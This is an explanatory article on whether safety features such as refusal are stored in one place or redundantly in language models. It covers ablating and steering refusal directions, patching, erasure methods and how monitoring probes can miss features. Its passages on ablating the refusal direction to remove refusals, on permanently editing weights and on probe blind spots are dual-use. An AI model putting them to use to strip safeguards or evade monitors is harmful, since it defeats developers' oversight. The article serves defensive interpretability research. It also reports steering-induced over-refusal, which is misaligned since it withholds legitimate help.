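# Single-sourced versus redundantly encoded safety features in neural networks

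## What it means for a safety feature to have one source or many

A trained neural network contains internal representations of the things it responds to, and some of them matter for safety. A language model may represent that a request is harmful, for example, or encode how to culture a dangerous pathogen. The network can store such a representation in one identifiable place or in several that can substitute for each other. The difference affects what a developer can later do with the model.

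A developer who publishes a chat model's weights, so that anyone can download and edit them, may want the model to keep refusing harmful requests even after someone disables part of the network. That developer needs the network to contain spare copies of whatever produces the refusals. Another developer may find that a model knows too much about pathogens and want to remove that knowledge permanently. Spare copies make this harder, because the deletion can fail if it misses one.

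### The parts of a language model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. Its attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units or neurons, transforms the vector at each token separately. Both write by addition. Leaving out some rescaling, a layer computes

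x′ = x + Attention(x), and then x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

so the vector at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have written. What an early layer writes therefore stays available to later layers unless something cancels it.

Activations are the vectors of values a network computes as it runs. A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the network represents in its activations and may act on. Features seldom correspond to single neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things, possibly because the network represents more features than it has dimensions. Researchers therefore usually look for a feature as a direction in activation space along which the feature's strength varies. This works for many features but not all, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field,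 treats it as only a useful approximation.

Researchers often look for features with probes or sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, trained to read one chosen feature from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require choosing a feature in advance. It is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. The number of dictionary entries for a concept depends partly on the autoencoder, so it is not a reliable count of the concept's copies in the model. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found separate entries with nearly identical directions, and Barez and colleagues report that retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start often reproduces fewer than half of its entries.

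### Finding, adding and removing a direction

Much of the research on refusal uses three formulas, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied to 13 open chat models. Write h for the residual-stream vector at one layer and one token. The first formula finds a direction by comparing averages:

r = mean(h on refused requests) − mean(h on answered requests)

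This r is the refusal direction. (Arditi and colleagues sorted requests into harmful and harmless, which comes to much the same thing in a model that refuses reliably.) After scaling r to length 1, a researcher can steer the model, that is, change its behaviour by shifting its activations while it runs:

h′ = h + a r

where the number a sets the strength of the push. Or the researcher can ablate the direction, removing whatever part of h lies along it:

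h′ = h − (h·r) r

The dot product h·r measures how far h extends along r.

Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, but a two-dimensional example shows how steering and ablation work. Suppose refused requests average (5, 5) and answered ones average (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit-length r is (0.6, 0.8). Steering a harmless request at (2, 1) with a = 5 adds (3, 4) and moves it to (5, 5), the refused average. Ablation instead subtracts a request's component along r. For a request at (5, 5), the dot product with r is 3 + 4 = 7, and subtracting 7r leaves (0.8, −0.6). For a request at (2, 1), the dot product is 2, and subtracting 2r leaves the same point. Ablation therefore removes the difference between the two averages at this layer and token, but the same information may sit at another token, or a later layer may write it in again.

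For that reason Arditi and colleagues ablated at every layer and every token, though they steered at only one layer. Ablation sharply reduced refusal of harmful requests. Steering caused over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga for physical health on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

### What happens when a location is gone

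A feature is single-sourced if its effect on behaviour depends on one identifiable location, so removing that location removes the effect. It is redundantly encoded if several locations carry it and any of them can produce the effect without the others. The copies need not be alike. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026), a paper on motor control, uses "redundancy" only for interchangeable elements and "degeneracy" for different elements that produce the same behaviour. Both count as redundant encoding here, since the only test is whether the effect survives when the other locations are removed.

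Whether a feature has one location or many depends on what counts as a location. The refusal direction is one location if someone ablates it at every layer. But many attention heads and MLPs can write to that direction, and to make the ablation permanent, Arditi and colleagues had to edit every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream. When many components write to a feature's single direction, removing one of them might change nothing, even though removing the direction stops the behaviour.

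Suppose a probe finds information about harmful requests at two locations, A and B. At least three arrangements would fit that finding, and only removal experiments can distinguish them.

| Arrangement | Remove A | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes refusal; B is a readable copy downstream | Refusal stops | Refusal continues | Refusal stops |
| A and B each suffice to cause refusal | Refusal continues | Refusal continues | Refusal stops |
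| A handles weapons, B handles fraud | Refusal stops for weapons only | Refusal stops for fraud only | Refusal stops for both |

People often confuse these arrangements, partly because removing B alone gives the same result in the first two rows. Barez and colleagues suggest that if ablating a feature leaves the behaviour in place, other features probably express the same concept, but it is also possible that the ablated feature never contributed to the behaviour. Steering helps to distinguish these cases, since amplifying the feature should produce refusal if it is a spare cause but not if it is an idle copy.

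Networks often contain copies of a feature that probes can read but that don't affect the output. The additive residual stream makes this easy, because one early source can leave a trace that probes pick up at every later layer. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a feature in Chameleon-7B, a model of text and images, that probes read uniformly well across all layers, although the layers are not causally equivalent. The useful place to intervene was layer 5, a hub. Information can also affect the output where probes read it poorly. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found both mismatches in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, the patches showing the objects influenced the answer, but a probe read the count from them poorly. In the final layer, a probe could read the count accurately from those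 patches, but they no longer influenced the answer.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap for a probe that reads truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer's activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each lines up with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer is to each. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Ablating features on both lists flipped up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features only on the probe list and 1% for random features. The difference was smaller in a stricter test, where they chose the features on one half of the data and ablated them on the other. Features on both lists then flipped 12% of the answers and features only on the probe list flipped 8.5%, so some of the latter probably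 have a small effect on the model's answers.

The clearest example of single-sourced refusal is OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that ablating the model's refusal direction reduced its refusal rate from 25% to zero. A probe for moral content still scored 100% afterwards, and the model's moral judgements hardly changed, so the remaining moral information was not enough to produce refusals.

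Models that reason in writing before they answer come closer to having a real second cause of refusal. According to *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), their refusals draw on parallel signals from the residual stream and from the written reasoning. Steering the activations was only partly effective when the reasoning text was held fixed, and more effective when the model could rewrite its reasoning under the steering. Neither signal therefore looks like a complete backup for the other.

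**Fragments.** In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose that ordinary training tends to fracture a concept into disconnected pieces, each of which the network uses in a different context. They compare the result to spaghetti code, with the same logic pasted into many files, and they call the pieces redundant. The pieces are redundant in the sense that one would have been enough, but they do not back each other up. If the arithmetic a network uses for physics breaks, the arithmetic it uses for calculus does not take over. The direct evidence comes from very small networks that each draw one picture, so the idea remains a hypothesis for large models.

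Refusal seems to be partly fragmented. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Ablating the safety direction nearly abolished safety refusals, so the other directions did not compensate for its loss. For incomplete or unsupported requests, a refusal rate of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 remained. But a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusal broadly, which suggests that the different kinds share a common component in addition to their specialised ones.

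### Preserve, remove, read

A developer can want three different things from a safety feature, and each makes its own demand on storage.

Preserving a protective feature, such as refusal or the recognition of harm, requires several causes that are each sufficient on their own. These causes must also fail independently, because backups don't help if one event disables them all, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Copies that can be read from the network's activations but don't cause the behavior add no protection, as in OLMo-3. A partial copy that works in only one context protects only that context.

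Removing a hazardous feature, such as knowledge of pathogens or a malicious persona, is easiest when the feature has one source. What else shares that source may also matter. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a post on experiments with small networks, distinguishes suppressing a concept while the model runs from permanently zeroing its weights. In those networks, suppression was selective even when the concept's dimension also served other purposes, but permanent deletion was selective only when the concept had the dimension to itself.

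Reading a feature, for instance to monitor for deception, requires a place in the network where the feature shows up whenever it affects behaviour. Extra readable copies do no harm and may be convenient. A second cause of the behaviour that bypasses the probe is a serious problem, because the model can then act on the feature without the probe detecting it. Splitting a feature into fragments also creates blind spots. Barez and colleagues describe an autoencoder feature for words that start with S which can fail to fire on "short", because a narrower feature for that word fires instead. A detector of harmful requests with the same defect would miss one type of harm but appear to work on the others.

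A developer may have more than one aim for the same subject matter, such as wanting a model to recognise malware but be unable to write it. In *SCA2*, z0u lists a toy version of this among the planned experiments for Sparse Concept Anchoring, a project on training networks to put a chosen concept in a known place. The experiment aims to stop a small model from completing colour-mixing equations while leaving it able to judge whether a finished equation is true.

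### The completeness problem

Suppose the second developer searches a trained model, finds five directions that carry knowledge of a pathogen, and ablates all five. The model then gives no dangerous answer to any test question, but a sixth direction may remain. z0u writes that when a concept is spread over redundant directions, a search can miss some of them, and suppressing the others may leave those intact. z0u calls this "a completeness problem no post-hoc method can rule out", where post-hoc means starting after training has ended. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, respond by choosing the concept's location before training starts.

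A successful intervention does not show that a safety feature has only one source. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to calling a structure "the mechanism" of a behaviour, because the phrase implies that there is no other, and the evidence often leaves alternatives open. Testing more prompts helps, but only for the range of prompts tested. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) argues that erasing a concept from a generative model for a narrow set of prompts does not show that the concept is gone everywhere.

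The missing sixth direction is more likely to be a fragment tied to a context nobody tested, or a copy too weak to act until further training strengthens it, than a full working copy. With a full copy, the model would keep giving dangerous answers after the other five were removed, and the tests would catch it. The same uncertainty helps the first developer, because an attacker who wants to remove a redundantly encoded refusal also has to find every copy.

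## When spare copies protect, and how to test for them

Signals from two locations in a network can combine like the inputs of a logic gate. Suppose locations A and B each signal that a request is harmful. If either signal alone makes the model refuse, A and B form an OR gate, and each is a spare for the other. If the model refuses only when both signals arrive, they form an AND gate, and losing either one stops the refusal. The signals can also add up, so losing one weakens the refusal without stopping it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call this an ADDER gate.

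A researcher can tell the gates apart by ablating the signals while the model is refusing and by adding them while it is not.

| Gate | Ablate A alone | Ablate A and B | Add A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Refusal continues | Refusal stops | Refusal appears |
| AND | Refusal stops | Refusal stops | Nothing changes |
| ADDER | Refusal weakens | Refusal stops | A weak tendency to refuse appears |

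Only the OR gate fully protects refusal against the loss of one location. The AND gate is more fragile than a single location would be, because an attacker can target either of two locations. So finding two locations that both matter is not evidence of a backup.

Transformers have no logic gates as separate parts, but sums and thresholds can produce them. Let x be 1 when A is active and 0 otherwise, let y do the same for B, and write ReLU(u) for the larger of u and 0, an operation that many networks apply at each neuron. Then

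OR: 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

AND: ReLU(x + y − 1)

The OR formula comes from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023), which describes a toy transformer built around it. Because the gates depend on thresholds, the same two locations, A and B, can behave differently on different prompts. Suppose refusal needs a total signal of 1. A and B might each supply 1.2 on a flagrant request, so either is enough, but only 0.6 each on a borderline request, so the model needs both. A researcher who tests only flagrant requests would overestimate how well the spare copy protects refusal on borderline ones.

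### Why ablating one part at a time misses spares

Researchers often look for the parts of a network behind a behaviour by ablating them one at a time and keeping those whose removal changes the output. This fails when either of two parts is enough to produce the behaviour, as in an OR gate. Ablating one changes nothing because the other still works, so the search discards both.

Some algorithms leave each discarded part out while they test the rest. When Conmy and colleagues ran one on their toy transformer, it discarded the first OR input it tested and kept the other, which by then was the only one left. A developer who trusted that result would think the feature was single-sourced, but a search in a different order would have pointed to a different source. Another method that Conmy and colleagues tried found neither input.

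Ablating parts in combination would solve the problem, but there are too many combinations to test. A model with 1,000 heads and MLPs has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and nobody knows in advance how many copies to look for.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an approach that takes less work. Activation patching means copying activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For refusal, one prompt might be a request for bomb instructions and the other a request for a cake recipe. Copying a part's cake activations into the bomb run ("noising") tests whether refusal depends on that part. Copying its bomb activations into the cake run ("denoising") tests whether the part is enough to produce a refusal. Noising finds both inputs of an AND gate but neither input of an OR gate, and denoising does the reverse.

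Denoising can mislead too, because a part in a late layer has already received the signals from earlier layers. Suppose A sits in an early layer and passes its signal to B in a later one, and only B triggers refusal. Patching either one into the cake run produces a refusal, but ablating either one stops the refusal, because B depends on A's signal. To show that A and B are spares for each other, a researcher must show that adding either one alone produces the behaviour and that ablating either one alone doesn't stop it.

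Chen and colleagues combined the two kinds of patching in GPT-2 small, an early language model. One of their tasks used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which the model should complete with "Mary". They labelled a connection between components OR if only denoising found it, AND if only noising found it, and ADDER if both did. Removing a single OR connection had little effect on the output, but this follows partly from the labels, since noising detects connections whose removal matters and OR connections are the ones it missed. A more informative result is that the OR gates almost always joined components to which earlier researchers had assigned the same function, while the AND gates tended to join components with different functions.

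In a comparison of equal-sized sets of connections, removing a set found by noising alone hurt the task less than removing a set found by both methods. These were simple language tasks, but the result implies that a developer who uses single ablations to locate and delete a hazardous feature will probably leave more of it behind than one who uses both methods.

Once a search has found candidate spare copies, including refusal directions that a developer trained as spares, joint ablation tests them directly by removing them together. Ablating many parts can stop refusals simply by damaging the model, so the test needs a control that ablates an equal number of random parts to show how much of the loss is general damage. The results are rarely as clear as those in the table, partly because of self-repair, in which a backup component typically makes up for only part of what the ablation removed.

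### What a spare copy is worth

The probabilities here are illustrations, not measurements of any model. Suppose an attack disables a given copy of a refusal mechanism with probability 0.1. If there are two copies, either of which can produce a refusal, and they fail independently, the attack disables both with probability

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Suppose each copy fails with probability 0.1, and a fifth of those failures have a cause that disables both copies, such as a phrasing that appeared nowhere in the safety training. The shared cause contributes 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Each copy fails for other reasons with probability 0.08, so both do so at once with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064. The total is about 0.026, more than two and a half times the 0.01 for independent copies.

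A third copy with the same weakness lowers the probability that all copies fail together only to about 0.0205, and more copies cannot bring it below 0.02. Halving the probability of the shared cause would help more than adding the third copy, since two copies would then fail together with probability 0.01 + 0.0064, or about 0.016. Once there are a few copies, common-cause failure therefore usually matters more than the number of copies.

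Spare copies also create false alarms. Suppose each of three copies wrongly signals harm on 2% of harmless requests, independently of the others. If any copy can trigger a refusal, the over-refusal rate is

1 − 0.98³ ≈ 0.059, or 5.9%

If refusal requires a majority of the three, the rate is

3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ ≈ 0.0012, or 0.12%

Majority voting gives up some protection in return. The table compares the two rules with a single copy, again assuming that each copy fails independently with probability 0.1.

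| Rule for refusing | Attack succeeds | Over-refusal | Copies an attacker must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 10% | 2% | 1 |
| Any of three copies | 0.1% | 5.9% | 3 |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 0.12% | 2 |

With voting, removing one copy means both remaining copies must signal harm before the model refuses, as in an AND gate. Shared errors also affect false alarms. If all three copies raised false alarms on exactly the same requests, both rules would over-refuse 2% of the time, so voting would lose its advantage.

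Spare copies make a feature harder to delete, because the developer has to find every copy. Suppose a hazardous feature has five copies and the developer has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance of finding all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To raise that to 90%, the developer would need about a 98% chance of finding each copy. A shared weakness helps here, because if the copies are so alike that a search that finds one finds them all, the chance of complete removal stays at 90%.

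These calculations treat failures as random, as they might be when ordinary users stumble on odd phrasings. But a determined attacker keeps trying prompts until one defeats every copy, then reuses it. Against such an attacker, the rarity of the shared weakness matters less than whether it exists and how long it takes to find.

### Voting with unreliable parts

John von Neumann (1956), in *Probabilistic Logics*, worked out how to build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. His simplest scheme runs three copies of a circuit and feeds their outputs to a "majority organ", a component that outputs whatever at least two of its inputs agree on. The organ itself makes an error with probability ε. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the final output is wrong with probability

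η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

where 3η² − 2η³ is the chance that at least two copies are wrong. If ε is small, tripling the circuit reduces error. If ε is 1/6 or more, repeating the procedure drives the error rate towards 1/2, where the output carries no information. And however good the copies are, the output cannot be more reliable than the last organ it passes through.

To get past that limit, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires. A bundle counted as "yes" if at least 93% of its wires were active and as "no" if at most 7% were. Extra components pushed each bundle back towards agreement after every step, and the design shuffled the wires so that errors within a bundle stayed independent. He calculated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires in place of each original wire to run for about eight hours between errors, if its basic parts failed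 0.5% of the time. He assumed throughout that parts fail independently, but acknowledged that dependent failures would be more realistic.

If every copy of a safety feature in a language model acts through the refusal direction, ablating that direction disables them all.

### Separately written programs that fail together

In N-version programming, N programmers or teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. Software engineers once hoped that programs written this way would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

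Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers used a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out mistakes the programs shared. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

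Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. Programs from different universities also failed together, and one pair, from Virginia and Irvine, did so 325 times.

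Some of the shared failures came from subtle mistakes that several programmers made. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. More than one overlooked one of the two angles that three points can form when they lie on a straight line. This oversight made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231. About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs.

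Voting still helped. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while a vote of three failed on 0.004%, or about 18 times less often. Based on the published failure counts, the vote would have failed more than 600 times less often than a single program if the programs had failed independently.

The experiment led to a long dispute. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, an advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the programs were small, poorly tested classroom exercises. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults, and cited a UCLA study that found very few identical ones. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They also objected to counting identical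 faults, because different faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. The UCLA study had not tested whether its programs failed on the same inputs.

The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on this point. They report that a NASA-led group, which included one of their critics, later analysed 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. Voting among those programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. The group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, states that the value of redundancy depends on how far design faults show up as independent failures.

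Knight and Leveson objected to assuming that program versions fail independently in safety-critical systems. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless, since they had studied only one problem, with short programs written mostly by people with little professional experience. Testing cannot easily settle whether the assumption holds in safety-critical systems, because failures are so rare. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that no experiment can justify it at the reliability such systems require.

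Cost was another obstacle, since N programs cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting again with multiple versions now that language models write programs cheaply. But versions written by one model may well share more faults than versions written by 27 students.

Copies of a safety feature inside one network have even more in common, because they come from the same training data and objective and often depend on the same early layers. We cannot tell from the software experiments how often such copies fail together, but the results make independent failure a poor default assumption, even for copies that work in different ways.

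### Spare capacity in ordinary networks

Ordinary training can make a network considerably redundant even when it isn't designed to. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this redundancy in image classifiers. They ablated units (set them to zero) in random order and tracked how quickly accuracy fell as the number of ablated units grew. A unit here is a neuron or, in networks that scan an image with learned filters, the output of one filter.

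One study compared networks trained on correct labels with networks trained on partly or wholly shuffled labels. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, and the networks that did so lost accuracy sooner under ablation. The pattern also appeared without shuffling. Among 200 networks with the same design and the same correctly labelled training images, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. The study's explanation is that memorising uses more of a network's capacity, so a random ablation is more likely to hit something the network needs.

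This tested what the networks use, since their later layers had to work with whatever remained. But random ablation resembles accidental damage more than an attack. A chat model could tolerate the loss of many random neurons and still stop refusing when someone removes one well-chosen direction. And because the test measures accuracy on the whole task, it could miss the loss of one small safety feature.

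Morcos and colleagues also found that units that responded mainly to one class of image mattered no more to the output than other units did, and in one set of networks they mattered somewhat less. A neuron that responds mainly to harmful requests could likewise be unimportant for refusal.

Dropout switches off a random fraction of units at each training step. Morcos and colleagues pointed out that this encourages spare copies only up to the number needed to survive losing that fraction. In their networks trained on shuffled labels, accuracy held up until about that fraction of units had been ablated, then fell quickly. Networks trained on correct labels with dropout fractions of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 were about equally robust. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made networks more robust to ablation even though it does not remove any units.

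Later work found information spread even more widely. Vedant Nanda (not Neel Nanda, Heimersheim's co-author), Speicher and colleagues (2023) studied 30 image networks in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*. They picked random neurons from the layer just before a network's output and trained a new linear probe on those neurons alone. In ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, a probe on a random 20% of the layer's 2,048 neurons could sort images into ten everyday categories with accuracy within 5% of that of the full layer. Different random picks gave very similar results, which is why they call the redundancy "diffused".

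The amount of redundancy depends on the task and the width of the layer. The researchers could keep 90% of the full ResNet50 layer's performance after discarding 90% of its neurons when classifying pet breeds, but only 20% when classifying flowers. When they retrained the network with only eight neurons in that layer, they needed almost all of them. Changing the dropout fraction from 0.1 to 0.8 again left the redundancy almost unchanged. This fits the earlier result for correctly labelled data and suggests that much of the spare capacity comes from having a wide layer.

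But Nanda and colleagues tested for diffused redundancy by training a new probe on each subset of neurons. A network that loses 80% of a layer has to continue with its existing later weights, so the result does not show that the network would still act on a feature after that loss. The result is still encouraging for a developer who wants to monitor a feature, since a probe may not need the whole layer.

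Average accuracy can also hide specific failures. When accuracy dropped in these experiments, it dropped mainly in a few classes. A monitor that reads part of a layer could likewise score well overall but miss one uncommon kind of harmful request.

### Erasing a feature from every linear probe

If a feature is readable from so many places, a developer who wants to remove it might keep erasing until no probe can find it. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, turned this idea into a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

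1. Train a linear classifier to predict the feature from the activations.
2. Remove from every activation vector the part that the classifier uses. For a two-class feature this is one direction, and the step is ordinary ablation.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

*Null It Out* removed gender information from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors, by repeatedly training a linear classifier to predict gender and then removing the direction it used. At first, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than chance.

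Ravfogel and colleagues describe gender as spread over dozens to hundreds of directions in the embeddings, but *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) reports that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' averages, gave comparable protection against linear classifiers. The number of rounds depends on which directions the classifiers happen to use, so it doesn't show that the embeddings held about 35 copies of gender.

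Suppose two neurons each carry the same signal, +1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, plus independent random noise of equal size. If INLP's classifier relies only on the first neuron, removing its direction leaves the second neuron intact, so INLP needs another round. But the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests points along (1, 1). Removing that direction leaves only the difference between the two neurons, in which the signals cancel. The signal therefore occupies a single direction, even though two neurons carry copies of it.

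Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the rounds with a single formula. The idea is to make the covariance between the activations and the feature zero, which for a two-class feature means giving both classes the same average. No linear probe trained with a standard loss can then do better than ignoring the activations. Among the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change:

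h′ = h − W⁻¹ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction and are uncorrelated. P projects onto the directions that covary with the feature after rescaling. For a two-class feature there is at most one such direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes. If the activations have an average of zero and need no rescaling, the formula reduces to ablating the difference-of-means direction, as *MidSteer* (2026) proves. LEACE therefore removes at most one direction for a two-class feature, whether one attention head writes to it or 50 do, so like INLP it cannot be used to count spare copies.

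Both methods can also miss nonlinear copies. After the 35 rounds of INLP, a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. For example, suppose two neurons each take the value 1 or −1, and a request is harmful exactly when the values match. Harmful requests sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE removes nothing and logistic regression can't separate them. But a network with one hidden layer can separate them perfectly. A transformer's MLPs also have one hidden layer, so the model could still use a feature that its developer believed was erased.

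Other methods use a different kind of classifier or train against it differently. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) contrasts covariance-based erasure with RLACE, which trains a projection against a linear predictor and so can also miss nonlinear copies. *Shielded Representations* (2023) repeats the erasure with neural-network classifiers, so it can remove some nonlinear copies. Even then, success shows only that classifiers of the chosen kind, trained on the available data, can no longer find the feature.

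A test can also miss a copy because of the data it uses. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier may fail to recover gender across all the biographies in a set but still recover it within the nurses' biographies. Similarly, an erasure fitted to a broad mixture of requests might leave harmfulness readable within chemistry questions if the signal there points in a different direction from the average.

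None of these methods establishes by itself whether the model uses the information it erases. If refusals continue after an erasure, the usual explanations for a failed ablation apply, and a nonlinear copy is another possible explanation. If refusals stop, the erased directions probably mattered, but 35 rounds of erasure may also have removed much other information, so a researcher should compare the result with removing 35 random directions. A probe that still works after an erasure does not settle the question either, as the OLMo-3 result showed.

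## How ordinary safety training stores refusal

Refusal of harmful requests is the most closely studied safety feature, so it gives the best evidence of what ordinary training produces. In 2024 researchers found one direction that controlled refusal in every model they tried. Later papers found cones of such directions, a separate direction for harmfulness, and different directions for different kinds of refusal. Most of these findings are compatible if refusal has many inputs but one shared switch, meaning a single internal quantity that makes the model refuse once it passes a threshold. Such a model could have many refusal directions without having a second copy of the switch.

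### A single direction in 13 models

For each model, Arditi and colleagues compared average activations on 128 harmful instructions with those on 128 harmless ones. They did this at every layer and at each template token after the user's instruction, which produced many candidate directions. They kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, without changing much else.

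The 13 chat models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. The final tests used 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry". They also had a second model check whether the responses to harmful instructions were unsafe, because a model can leave out these phrases and still give no harmful help.

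These tests showed that each model had at least one direction that most of its refusals depended on and that was enough to cause refusals, but they did not rule out other such directions. Arditi and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models, which have not yet had chat or safety training, already refuse some harmful requests. But a base model's refusal direction had only a limited effect in the trained version of the same model, so later training seems to change that direction.

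### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, set two requirements for a refusal direction. Adding more of it must steadily raise the probability of refusal, and ablating it must make the model answer harmful requests it used to refuse while leaving its behaviour on harmless ones alone. They searched for directions that meet these requirements by optimisation, without relying on the difference between averages. Then they looked for whole regions of such directions. An N-dimensional refusal cone is the set

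R = {λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and not all of them zero}

where the b's are perpendicular vectors of length 1 and every direction in the set meets both requirements. In two dimensions the cone is the quarter-plane between b₁ and b₂. The λ's can't be negative because a negative amount could work against refusal.

Every model tested from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had cones of up to five dimensions. As the cones gained dimensions, more of the directions inside them had little effect. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did, possibly because their residual streams are wider.

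A five-dimensional cone does not seem to be five copies of refusal, because ablating any one direction in the cone is supposed to stop refusals. If the directions were redundant copies, the model would still refuse after one was ablated.

In a toy model, a single threshold can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose a later layer adds up a request's coordinates along b₁ and b₂, and the model refuses if the total exceeds 1.5. Harmful requests sit at (1, 1) and harmless ones at (0, 0). Ablating either direction lowers a harmful request's total from 2 to 1, so the model stops refusing it. Adding two units along either direction raises a harmless request's total from 0 to 2, so the model refuses it.

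Every direction in between works too. For a direction at angle θ from b₁, ablating it leaves a harmful request with a total of 1 − sin 2θ, which is at most 1. Adding two units along it gives a harmless request a total of 2(cos θ + sin θ), which is at least 2. The whole quarter-plane is therefore a refusal cone, even though the toy model has only one sum and one threshold.

### Directions that do not affect each other

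Perpendicular directions can still influence each other as signals pass through the network. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference-of-means direction, the kind Arditi and colleagues used. Ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

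cos(x, λ) = cos(x with μ ablated, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x with λ ablated, μ)

Here x is the layer's activation vector and cos is cosine similarity. The condition means that ablating either direction does not change how strongly the other is present in the activations. The researchers trained directions to meet this condition as closely as possible, measured at the last token of harmful prompts.

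They found several such directions per model, each nearly independent of the difference-of-means direction and of those found before it. Ablating each one lowered refusal more than ablating a random direction did, though the effect shrank with each new direction. When they ablated the directions together in Gemma 2 2B, refusal fell further with each one added, with diminishing returns after the fourth. Ablating several difference-of-means directions from different layers gave no such gain, which suggests that those directions all capture the same thing.

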